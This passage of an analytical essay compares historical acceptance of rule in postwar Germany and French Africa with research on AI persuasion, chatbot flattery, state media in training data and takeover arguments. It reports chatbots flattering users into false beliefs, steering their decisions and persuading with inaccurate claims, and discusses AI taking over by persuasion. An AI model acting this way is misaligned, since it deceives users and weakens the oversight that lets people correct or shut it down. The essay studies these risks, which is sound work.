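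Others agreed with the doctrine itself. A third of those surveyed in the American zone said that Jews should not have the same rights as "Aryans". The pollsters also asked half of a sample whether they had agreed before the war that areas with large German minorities should join Germany, and the other half whether they had agreed with *Hitler* when he said so. In the first group 36 per cent said they had, and in the second 39 per cent. Hitler's name made no real difference there or in a similar question about Jews profiting from the war, which suggests that he had taken up opinions many people already held. This conclusion is only tentative, because people were recalling after defeat what they had thought in 1939.

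Support for the "good idea" rose again after the summer of 1946. Food was short, and the tribunals that judged former Nazis became steadily less popular. People were also comparing National Socialism with communism, and the share who would choose National Socialism rose from about 15 per cent in 1946 to 40 per cent in February 1949, according to the same archive's *OMGUS Survey on the Choice between National Socialism and Communism (1946–49)*. The under-30s, whom the Nazis had schooled, were among the groups most favourable to the "good idea" in August 1947, at 68 per cent.

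None of this brought the regime back. In a poll taken after the Suez war of 1956, 42 per cent still thought Hitler would have been a great statesman without the Second World War, yet only 3 per cent would have welcomed and supported a new Nazi movement (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Every Fourth German Still Wants No Jews in Germany, Poll Reveals*). The Socialist Reich Party, led by former Nazis, won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951, but West Germany's constitutional court banned it the next year. Merritt (1980), in *Political perspectives in Germany*, concludes from the American surveys that by the mid-1950s most West Germans had rejected the trappings of Nazism and wanted the world to stop talking about it.

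In later polls, the share of Germans who thought Hitler would have been a great statesman fell by 11 points between 1959 and 1961, but the share who denied it rose only from 42 to 43 per cent. Most of the lost support went to "don't know". Some Germans may have been losing their admiration, and others may have learned not to mention it. The evidence that opinion on Jews changed is stronger. Between 1952 and 1963 the share saying that Germany was *not* better off without them doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, while the undecided share barely changed, from 43 to 42 per cent. By then the country had grown much richer, and unemployment had fallen from about 11 per cent in 1950 to under 1 per cent in 1961, so the Nazis' claim that only they could provide jobs was no longer plausible.

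### French Africa in 1958

On 28 September 1958, France's African territories voted on a new constitution. A territory that voted yes would join a French Community and have its own government, but France would control its defence, foreign policy and currency. The Wilson Center's *Nationalism and Decolonization in Africa during the Cold War* (2008) notes that Charles de Gaulle had made clear that a no meant immediate independence. In Guinea, about 95 per cent voted no. Every other territory voted yes, and in the Ivory Coast the official yes vote was over 99.9 per cent.

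*The independence movement in Guinea* (Du Bois, 1962) describes how de Gaulle toured the territories in August to ask for a yes vote. In Conakry, Guinea's capital, Sékou Touré, the trade unionist who led Guinea's main party, told him that Guineans would rather be poor and free than rich and enslaved. De Gaulle then told the crowd that France would not stop them from leaving but would act accordingly.

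Payment is a better explanation for the yes votes than gratitude or conviction. The yes share was 97 or 99 per cent, and few free electorates agree on anything to that extent. Coffee growers in the Ivory Coast and groundnut growers in Senegal relied heavily on French subsidies and protected markets, which a no vote would have put at risk overnight. Guinea would lose money too, but it had large deposits of bauxite, the ore from which aluminium is made, and so perhaps better prospects on its own.

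Pressure is easiest to see in Niger, where the governing party, Sawaba, also campaigned for a no vote. French administrators and the chiefs who depended on them worked against the campaign. The official result was 78 per cent yes, but turnout was only about 37 per cent. Guinea had abolished its canton chiefs at the end of 1957, so the French no longer had chiefs there who might have secured a yes vote.

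The historian Elizabeth Schmidt compares the eight territories of French West Africa in *Anticolonial Nationalism in French West Africa* (2008) and finds that they differed mainly in their parties. Guinea's party was a branch of the Rassemblement Démocratique Africain, an alliance of parties across French Africa led by Houphouët-Boigny of the Ivory Coast. In Schmidt's account, left-wing activists among the Guinean party's ordinary members had fought their leaders for a decade over what it should demand. By 1958 the party united men and women, Muslims and Christians, and several language groups. Touré committed it to a no vote only two weeks before the referendum.

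Schmidt's explanation is the most persuasive, and it also applies to the yes votes. Guineans were nearly as unanimous as Ivorians, which suggests that in both places most people voted the way a dominant party asked them to. The parties differed in whether their members could push them away from France. Conviction surely mattered in Guinea, where people knew they might suffer for their choice, but we can't tell from a 95 per cent vote how many people voted out of conviction.

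France punished Guinea for its vote. It stopped its aid and recalled its administrators, teachers and doctors within weeks, and some of them took equipment or destroyed files. When Guinea introduced its own currency in 1960, French intelligence forged large quantities of it, according to later accounts by officers involved. EBSCO's *Guinea Gains Independence from France* describes how Kwame Nkrumah's Ghana lent the new state £10 million and how territories that had voted yes began to reconsider. France then agreed that they could become independent and keep its help, and by the end of 1960 all of those in French West and Equatorial Africa had done so. About two years earlier, when leaving meant losing that help, they had voted almost unanimously to stay.

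### Gerschewski's three pillars

Political scientists have tried to generalise from many more cases. In *The three pillars of stability*, Gerschewski (2013) argues that autocracies last because of legitimation, repression and co-optation. Co-optation means binding potential rivals to the regime with posts, money or seats in a parliament. He thought earlier researchers had paid too little attention to legitimation. In his later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, he matches each pillar to a threat. Rulers legitimate themselves to ordinary citizens, repress the opposition and co-opt the elite.

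Gerschewski also distinguishes two kinds of legitimation. Support can rest on an ideology, a religion or a leader's charisma, or on performance, such as growth and public order. His first pillar therefore covers two rather different things, much as Gramsci's "consent" did. Someone who supports a government in exchange for growth may withdraw that support in a recession.

One pillar can substitute for another or damage it. A regime with little to offer its elite may need more police. A regime that commits a massacre can lose the support of people who had thought it decent, which is why the dictators Guriev and Treisman describe hid their violence.

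Statistical tests of the theory have been disappointing. In 2014, Aurel Croissant and Hans Lueders tested it on autocracies that hold elections and found that it explained little about which competitive ones survived. In *Legitimation, cooptation, and repression and the survival of electoral autocracies*, Carsten Schneider and Seraphine Maerz (2017) objected to testing each pillar separately and looked at how the three combine. This seems the right approach if a strong pillar can make up for a weak one, but with three factors and a modest number of regimes, many combinations have only a handful of cases.

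Legitimation is also the hardest pillar to measure. Researchers can count political prisoners and parliamentary seats more easily than believers. The Loop's *Why autocrats’ strategies of legitimation are worth studying* points out that autocracies restrict fieldwork and that people censor themselves when they think the state is listening. Many tests therefore measure a regime's claims about itself or its economic performance. If such a test finds that legitimation has no effect, the reason may be that belief doesn't matter or that the test didn't measure it.

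### What ended acceptance

Dictators are usually overthrown by people close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed only 32. But a coup usually replaces the ruler without changing much for everyone else. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found that more than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down after 1946 gave way to another autocracy.

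Some rulers gave up power after they lost faith in their right to rule, or at least in using force to defend it. Soviet leaders gave up control of Eastern Europe in 1989. In South Africa, the largest Afrikaner church, which had once defended apartheid from the Bible, said in 1986 that the Bible could not justify it, and in 1992 almost 69 per cent of white voters backed negotiations to end white minority rule. By then sanctions, debt and years of revolt in the townships had made apartheid expensive. White South Africans may have changed their minds partly for that reason, and nobody can say how many would have done so otherwise.

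Organisation seems to have mattered most to what happened next. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They attribute the difference mainly to the number of participants, because far more people can join a strike than a guerrilla army, and a large crowd is more likely to include soldiers' relatives. People may also choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak, though Chenoweth and Stephan tried to account for this.

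An outside example shows people that another order is possible, so it should have the most effect on those who are resigned to the existing one. Independent Ghana was such an example for Guinea, and Guinea was one for its neighbours. But people also need an organisation to act on the example. Niger's voters had the same example and a party that wanted independence, but the chiefs and the administration were stronger than the party.

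Material failure is probably the most common trouble rulers face and the least reliable at ending their rule. Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone found that droughts in sub-Saharan Africa made democratic reform somewhat more likely, and Chinese peasants rebelled more often in dry years. But hungry people may blame the weather or a foreign enemy. In 1947, Germans were living in the ruins the Nazis had brought on them, yet more than half still thought Nazism had been a good idea.

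## What AI systems have been shown to do to people's beliefs

Large language models are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that answer in ordinary language. Unlike a radio broadcast or a textbook, which gives everyone the same message, they can answer objections. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots built on these models every week. Researchers can randomly assign who talks to a chatbot, so their estimates of cause and effect are much cleaner than those from studies of Nazi radio. But most of their subjects were paid volunteers who chatted for about ten minutes, and their situation was very different from that of people living under a regime.

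### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. Each person rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The researchers measured the model's effect as the difference between these people's average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

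One version of GPT-4o, a model by the American company OpenAI, raised agreement by 8.6 points, and a later version of about the same size raised it by 11.8. The two differed in their post-training, the stage in which a company shapes how a trained model responds. Making a model ten times larger added only about 1.6 points.

The researchers also tested the common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each person. Giving the models information about a person's views and background added less than half a point on average. Telling the models to use facts and evidence helped far more, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more agreement.

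But only 81 per cent of the claims were accurate overall, and the later GPT-4o got only 62 per cent right when told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

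In a British experiment, a conversation with an AI model shifted people's views 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for either interactive or tailored messages over a generic one on controversial American issues. The British experiment was much larger, so it could better detect a difference of a few points, but the two studies also differed in country, issues and models.

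Governments and large companies may not be the only ones with such persuaders. Hackenburg and his colleagues trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had a small, freely available model send that reply. The small model's effect rose from about 6 to 9 points, matching the earlier GPT-4o. Dissidents could use the same method as easily as a propaganda office if they could reach people with it.

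### Debaters, canvassers and voters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a preprint first released in June 2026, compared AI with four groups of human persuaders, including people who persuade for a living. The AI and the humans each had to change a stranger's opinion of a British policy in a typed conversation. One group, the tournament winners, was the best tenth or so of 1,154 ordinary people who had competed at this task for three weeks. Another was debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

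| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

These points measure an average shift, which can come from many small movements or a few large ones. This differs from the persuasion rate used for newspapers and television, which counts people who change sides. In the same study, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The 48 per cent figure is closer to a persuasion rate, but it includes people who would have changed sides after a chat about something else.

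Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The AI normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly a debater's speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12.

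So the AI won mostly by saying more. That is less alarming than if it had understood people better than they understand themselves, but it doesn't help listeners much. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. The typed format also favored the AI, because the humans weren't allowed to paste in prepared text and nobody could hear or see the canvassers.

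In a final experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave about 7 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. This shows that the effect extends beyond questionnaire answers, though a pound that someone has just received is easy to give away.

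In a *Nature* study published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Experiments during election campaigns in Canada and Poland also moved voters, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. A real campaign could be worse for voters in one respect, because nobody would have to warn them that a chatbot was trying to persuade them.

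### How long the effects last

In the 2025 British study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the shift among voters in Lin's study remained some weeks later. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues went back in September 2026 to people who had talked to the AI or to a human five to ten months earlier.

| Shift in opinion, in points | Just after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
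|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

At the follow-up, the human effect was too small to detect, and the AI's was about a seventh of its original size. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children no longer gave more than the others when they received a new pound. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, and only 2,782 people re-rated their opinions. Still, the pattern is plausible, since most people had probably not thought about the policy again.

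Fourteen minutes of typing still produced a seventh of the effect. Germans who went to school under Hitler kept some of what they learned for fifty years, but they had heard it daily from teachers, parents and the Hitler Youth. The fair comparison would be with people who had argued with the same chatbot every week for years, but these experiments didn't include any.

### State media in the training data

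In all of these experiments, somebody told the model what to argue. A government can also influence a model that nobody has instructed, because models learn from published text and governments control much of it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traced this influence in the case of China. Margaret Roberts, whose work on censorship distinguished fear, friction and flooding, was a co-author.

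Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. This material was 41 times as common in the collection as Chinese-language Wikipedia, according to the researchers' article for general readers in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

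Companies rarely publish their training data, and they might filter out state media before training a model. To check, Waight and her colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models correctly completed 3 to 10 per cent of these phrases, at least as high a rate as for ordinary phrases from the web. This is good evidence that the companies had not removed the material.

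To test the effect of state media, the researchers used it to further train Llama 2, an openly available model. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time, where no effect would have given about 50 per cent. The original model's answers described China as an autocracy, but after the training they called it a democracy whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy". The researchers advise caution because the text a model has seen last influences it more than the same text would if mixed into the rest of its training data.

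They then compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine people who did not know which language each answer came from judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. A wider audit covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly in that country. Answers in the local language favoured the government more than answers in English did in countries where the press was less free, but the language made little difference where the press was free.

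The audit of 37 countries can't show that censorship was the cause. People who write in Vietnamese or Turkmen may like their governments better than foreigners do, or may think it unsafe to criticise them in public. If they are being cautious, the model has been trained on what Scott called the public transcript, and slogans like the greengrocer's sign, which nobody in the shop read, would become part of answers that people do read.

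The models in the original paper were out of date by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated their tests on newer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. With GPT-5.5 and 38 countries, they found the same relation between press freedom and favourable answers. They say they have no evidence that governments have tried to influence models this way, but they expect governments to try. Chinese propagandists wrote for Chinese readers, and the effect on American chatbots seems to have been accidental.

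Waight and her colleagues measured what models answer, not how the answers affect readers' beliefs. Hackenburg's experiments make such an effect likely, but the models in those experiments were arguing a case as hard as they could. A mildly favourable answer to a question about the Chinese parliament would presumably change any one reader's beliefs less. But it might also meet less resistance, since the reader has asked for information and has no reason to expect an argument.

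### Users who defer to a chatbot

People who let a chatbot judge for them don't need persuading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. The researchers, some of whom Anthropic employed, used Claude to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read private messages, and checked a sample against human judgements. More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one step of the human rating on a four-step scale.

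The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not their own, or with actions that did not fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might badly distort a user's picture of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculated that a chatbot holding 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software.

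In some conversations, the chatbot wrote every message that a user sent to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and told the user how many hours to wait before replying. Some users later regretted sending such messages and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Others called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though this was rarer still.

Most distortions of reality came from flattery. The chatbot agreed, often in capital letters, with what the user already suspected, for instance that intelligence agencies were following him. This is harmful, but it is almost the opposite of belief management, since no ruler gains when a man becomes surer that the government is persecuting him. The users who asked permission are closer to the subject of domination. But the study assessed single conversations and could not follow anyone over time, so it can't show whether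 these users were losing the habit of deciding for themselves or only asking for company.

Users can rate Claude's answers with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Companies use people's preferences to train their models, so they could unintentionally make a chatbot more flattering and more controlling. Anthropic's own scoring model, which it had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, also sometimes gave higher scores to the worrying answers. The researchers acknowledge that many people may simply want to defer. The ratings may also be skewed, because few users rate answers and those pleased with a flattering reply may be more likely to do so.

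The rated conversations also contained more worrying cases in late 2025 than a year earlier, especially after May. The researchers could not say why. The chatbot may have changed, users may have come to trust it more, or different people may have started rating their conversations.

### Models that learn from the people they influence

A chatbot that learns from its users may reinforce the opinions they already hold. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues worked out when this would happen. They imagined a group of people who each have some evidence about a question, and a model that collects their opinions, combines them and reports the result to everyone. People treat the model's view as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions. They become more confident, the model's view comes to reflect that confidence, and they count it as further evidence.

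Whether this runs out of control depends on trust. Let N be the number of people plus the model. Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives each person's opinion and λ₂ the weight each person gives the model's, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group never settles on the truth, and its members become more and more sure of something false. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 is exactly 1. Below the threshold, the same people find the right answer.

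That threshold is surprisingly low because the model leaves out most of what corrects mistakes. The people in it never speak to one another or work out that the AI is repeating their own beliefs. Trust also tends to fall as a group grows, as Qiu and his colleagues concede. In their result, the group may settle on an error that suits the rulers or on one that suits their enemies.

They then replaced the equations with a simulation. A hundred simulated people, each played by a small language model, began with opinions taken from an online debating forum on topics such as whether a falling population is good for the young. They consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, their opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. Since a language model played every part, the result may show how such models respond to an instruction to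 trust an expert, and real people might be more stubborn.

For evidence about real people, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a website offering access to OpenAI's models. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were and tested whether variety began to fall faster when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion began to fall faster at all three switches they could test, though other measures of variety gave less consistent results. Over the whole year, such ideas became less varied among users of GPT-4 and more varied among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5.

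The researchers call this early evidence, which is about right. Among the 1 per cent of people who used the site most, all six measures fell after the switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. A new version may also attract different questions for reasons unrelated to what the model learned from its users. And what people type to a chatbot is only a rough guide to what they think. If they begin to use it mainly for essays and cover letters, their messages will become more alike even if their beliefs stay the same.

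### From opinions to obedience

The experimenters paid people to talk about politics, which most people have little wish to do. When Chen and Yang gave Beijing students free access to foreign news, hardly any of them read it until the researchers offered money for correct answers to questions about it. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of people an AI message reaches varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach may matter more. A chatbot that can shift a willing participant's views by 13 points has no effect on someone who closes the window. A government that built a chatbot into schools, tax forms and telephones would solve the problem of reach, but these experiments don't show what it would gain.

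They also measured only what subjects thought of a policy or a candidate, or how many pence they gave away. None measured whether people had become readier to obey an authority they could not check, or less willing to join a strike, which is what a historian of domination needs to know. In Huang's experiment in China, crude propaganda lowered people's opinion of the government but still made them less willing to protest, which suggests that opinions are a poor substitute for measuring obedience.

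The closest evidence on political action suggests that chatbots can increase it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which chatbots persuaded people to sign real petitions. The conversations that changed opinions most were not necessarily the ones that got people to act. But the researchers who ran that experiment had told the chatbots to encourage action, and nobody knows how well the same models would do if told to discourage it.

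## The argument that AI could produce the same acceptance

Kokotajlo argued in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) that AI could become good at changing people's beliefs well before it could do most human work. By persuasion tools he meant software that tests which political messages work, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and programs that coach someone through a conversation. These tools could learn from millions of conversations, whereas earlier propagandists learned slowly, if at all, what had worked.

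He did not expect them to drive the world mad, because he thought they would improve gradually and defences would improve too. He expected people to become worse at working out together what is true, though the decline would be "not a massive one". Even a small decline worried him because it would make it harder for a society to notice that it was losing control of AI.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that the date to worry about is the point of no return, which could come years before the takeover. He gave three examples. A company might have a superhuman system that nobody knows how to make safe, while its rivals are about to build their own. Weaker AI might earn so much money that politicians refuse to restrict it. Or persuasion tools might leave people so divided that nobody can get governments to take the danger seriously.

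Only the example of persuasion tools depends on changing beliefs, and even there people have not accepted anything. They are too busy fighting one another. The argument that AI could bring about acceptance combines his two essays with the history of earlier rulers:

1. Belief has replaced part of the force that rule would otherwise require.
2. AI systems are becoming a main channel of information and advice.
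3. They can shape belief at least as well as earlier channels did.
4. People who accept a loss of control do not try to reverse it.
5. So the point of no return could pass before anyone sees any harm.

### Does rule need belief?

History supports a modest version of the claim that belief replaces force. Some Germans who grew up under Hitler still hated Jews fifty years after anyone required it of them, and students in Beijing trusted their government less after reading the foreign press. But American slaves and Indian untouchables obeyed mostly because of force and dependence. The people who believed most firmly in a ruling order were often those it favoured.

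Writers on lasting totalitarianism rely much less on belief. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes how a dictator might use AI to stay in power for thousands of years. Foreign enemies, resistance at home and the deaths of leaders have brought down earlier totalitarian regimes. A dictator with advanced AI might overcome all three without needing his subjects to believe in him, by using better weapons to defeat other states, watching everyone who could resist him, and leaving an AI system in charge to pursue his aims after his death.

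80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of this happening over the next century or so at below 1 per cent. It also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Both figures are guesses. 80,000 Hours chose a low one partly because it expects people to try hard to stop something so obviously terrible. If AI persuaded enough of them that the regime was decent, or that resistance was pointless, they would try less hard. People's beliefs could therefore matter even to a dictator who relied mainly on force.

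### Chatbots as a source of news and advice

The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 per cent of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and the share was 17 per cent among the youngest adults. Only 1 per cent called AI their main source of news, and Press Gazette (2026) notes that use of AI for news was not rising in Britain or the United States.

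AI is still far from being a main channel for news. The claim is more plausible for advice, since people also ask chatbots about their health, work and marriages, and few newspapers or radio stations ever answered such questions personally. Users also seem less passive than the argument suggests. In 27 markets, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news, and nearly half of those (4 per cent of all people) said they always or often clicked through to the original story, though people may exaggerate how often they check.

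Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, compare the power of AI companies over knowledge with that of the Catholic Church in Galileo's time. The Church condemned the idea that the earth moves around the sun, made Galileo recant under threat of prison, and banned his book. In both cases, they find, a few gatekeepers appeal to something above ordinary dispute, the Church to scripture and the companies to the objectivity of statistics. Torkestani and Mansouri call this newer kind of legitimacy "rational-technical" authority and add it to Max Weber's types of authority.

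They also point out that the Church announced its decrees in public, while a company can change its rules for billions of people overnight without most of them noticing. And they think early believers trusted the Church and relied on it, while people now rely on AI systems they say they distrust.

The comparison fits censorship better than persuasion, because Galileo gave in to a threat. His case can't show what ordinary Catholics believed, and records from other churches show how hard that is to find out. The gap between reliance and trust also looks smaller in the Reuters Institute's survey, where 44 per cent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. A person who uses a chatbot without trusting it is closer to the villager who pays his lord without believing in him. Oguz (2025) argues in *Authoritarian Recursions* that institutions use AI to make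 hierarchy look like efficiency, but doesn't measure whether anyone has come to accept that hierarchy.

### Better persuaders than radio?

In experiments, chatbots changed opinions more than champion debaters did, but most of the effect faded within months, and nobody has compared chatbots with years of daily radio or schooling. Evidence on social media feeds, which reach far more people, is mixed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment in which Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw, which changed the emotions they expressed. The effect was tiny, however, and was detectable because the sample was so large.

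Kokotajlo thought it possible but unlikely that truth would win if every side had equally good tools, because the internet had not had that result. This was his impression, and he offered no measurements to support it.

He also expected people to use persuasion tools on themselves and their own side, which would make existing beliefs harder to shift. The experiments hardly tested this, because they were mostly attempts to change people's minds. The flattering conversations that Sharma and colleagues found are closer to what he described. Rulers could use such a tool to keep their supporters loyal, but it would also make their opponents harder to persuade.

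### From acceptance to the point of no return

People who sincerely believe that their loss of control is right are unlikely to try to reverse it. Other kinds of acceptance are less stable. East Germans who had obeyed for decades filled the streets within weeks in 1989, and French African territories that had voted to stay with France wanted independence once they saw that Guinea had survived it. People who accept AI direction because it serves them well may also stop if the service gets worse.

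The loss would be permanent only if something besides belief prevented a reversal. For example, people might no longer be able to switch the systems off, or the economy might collapse without them. Otherwise, people misled by AI could still change their minds and act, as many Germans slowly changed theirs after 1945. We can't learn from studies of persuasion whether AI systems will ever be that hard to remove, because that depends on the systems' abilities and how much we rely on them.

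The claim that no harm would be visible beforehand is also uncertain. Kokotajlo acknowledged that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that this might already have begun. A slow loss would give people time to notice small harms and react, although each year might also leave them fewer ways to react.

The argument is stronger if it is limited to the people who could intervene. Insiders removed most of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after 1946, and perhaps a few thousand executives, engineers and officials could shut down a dangerous AI system. Those people probably use AI more than most, and many of them earn their living from it. If they stopped wanting to intervene, it might not matter what everyone else believed.

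### Who would be the ruler?

A government or company might use AI to rule, or AI systems might themselves come to rule. History is a better guide to the first case, because people who use AI would have familiar motives and leave familiar evidence. The Chinese government wrote down what it wanted its textbooks to achieve, and leaked emails from Jiangxi showed how its propagandists worked. A government that trained a chatbot to praise it would presumably have to give someone similar instructions, which an opponent might find.

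AI systems could come to rule if they had aims of their own and the ability to pursue them. People might also hand decisions over to AI one after another until they could not take them back, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. The persuasion experiments can't show that a chatbot would seek power, because the researchers told the chatbots what to argue. Sharma and colleagues also reported no sign that the chatbot was pursuing power over the users who called it "Master".

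Kokotajlo imagined two cases that could look alike from outside. In one, an AI takes over by persuasion and leaves human soldiers, managers and scientists in their jobs, so it looks as if one group of people has conquered the others. In the other, members of a movement use persuasion tools on themselves to become more faithful. Nobody has to be in command, but the members find it harder and harder to change their minds.

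### Good advice and managed belief

The most serious objection to this argument is that people may follow AI because its advice is good. Sharma and colleagues compare a person who uses GPS with one who can navigate by the stars. The GPS user has lost a skill, but he still sees the world accurately and goes where he wants, so they don't regard him as disempowered. They also say that deference is not harmful in itself, since children rightly defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to accept someone's authority. On this view, it is sensible for a man to let a chatbot plan his pension because it does so better than he could.

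The objection is right that reliance alone is not evidence of manipulation. But a good service can be part of domination, as in the villager's bargain with his lord. The quality of the service does not show that people could check the power behind it if that power began to harm them.

Warranted trust depends on the quality of the advice, so it should fall when the advice turns out to be bad. A driver soon learns that GPS has sent him the wrong way, but a voter who asks a chatbot whether his country is a democracy may never learn that the answer was slanted. Warranted trust should also survive the user's learning how it arose, a test that follows from Colburn's idea of covert influence. If a user learns that a company trained its chatbot to flatter him, and still wants its advice because independent tests show that it is accurate, he has a good reason to trust it. He should also be able to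 stop using it without great difficulty, since otherwise his continued use proves little.

People who have good reason to trust a chatbot's arithmetic can come to trust its answers about politics too. According to the Reuters Institute, a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a news source is, and this use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. Waight and colleagues found that chatbots' answers in local languages tend to favour the government in such countries. Some people who ask a chatbot for an independent check may therefore get the government's view, even if no official intended it.

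### Why users' approval can't settle it

Companies could ask users whether a chatbot serves them well. But in the study by Sharma and colleagues, users gave high ratings to the worrying conversations, perhaps because the chatbot had misled them or because they wanted someone else to decide for them.

Kanwal and Tran explain why high approval of a system can't show whether it respects people's choices or gets them to comply "by shaping what humans come to want". People form their preferences partly through using the system, so it helps to produce the opinions they use to judge it.

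They propose several limits on how AI may change people. One is that a person should still endorse the change when looking back. But by then the system has helped to form the preferences he judges by, so the most effective manipulation would pass this test. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in about a hundred conversations. Users who had sent messages that the chatbot wrote often regretted it at once. But most of those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept believing them, so regret seems to reveal bad actions better than false beliefs.

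Another limit compares a person's preferences with what they would have been otherwise:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here θ_t stands for the person's preferences at time t, π is how the AI system behaves, and π₀ is a baseline, such as doing almost nothing. E is the average outcome under each, and d measures the distance between the two. Kanwal and Tran would cap Δ both at every moment and in total over time. This avoids relying on the person's final opinion, but nobody can observe θ directly, and someone has to choose the baseline.

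They concede that a baseline of no intervention fails when people's existing preferences come from injustice. A chatbot that told Jayamma, the brick carrier in Kerala, what women earned elsewhere might greatly change what she wanted, and that change would count against the chatbot under the cap. Their rule that a system should not add to people's factual errors is easier to apply, because outsiders can check facts. The most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments got many facts wrong and would probably break this rule.

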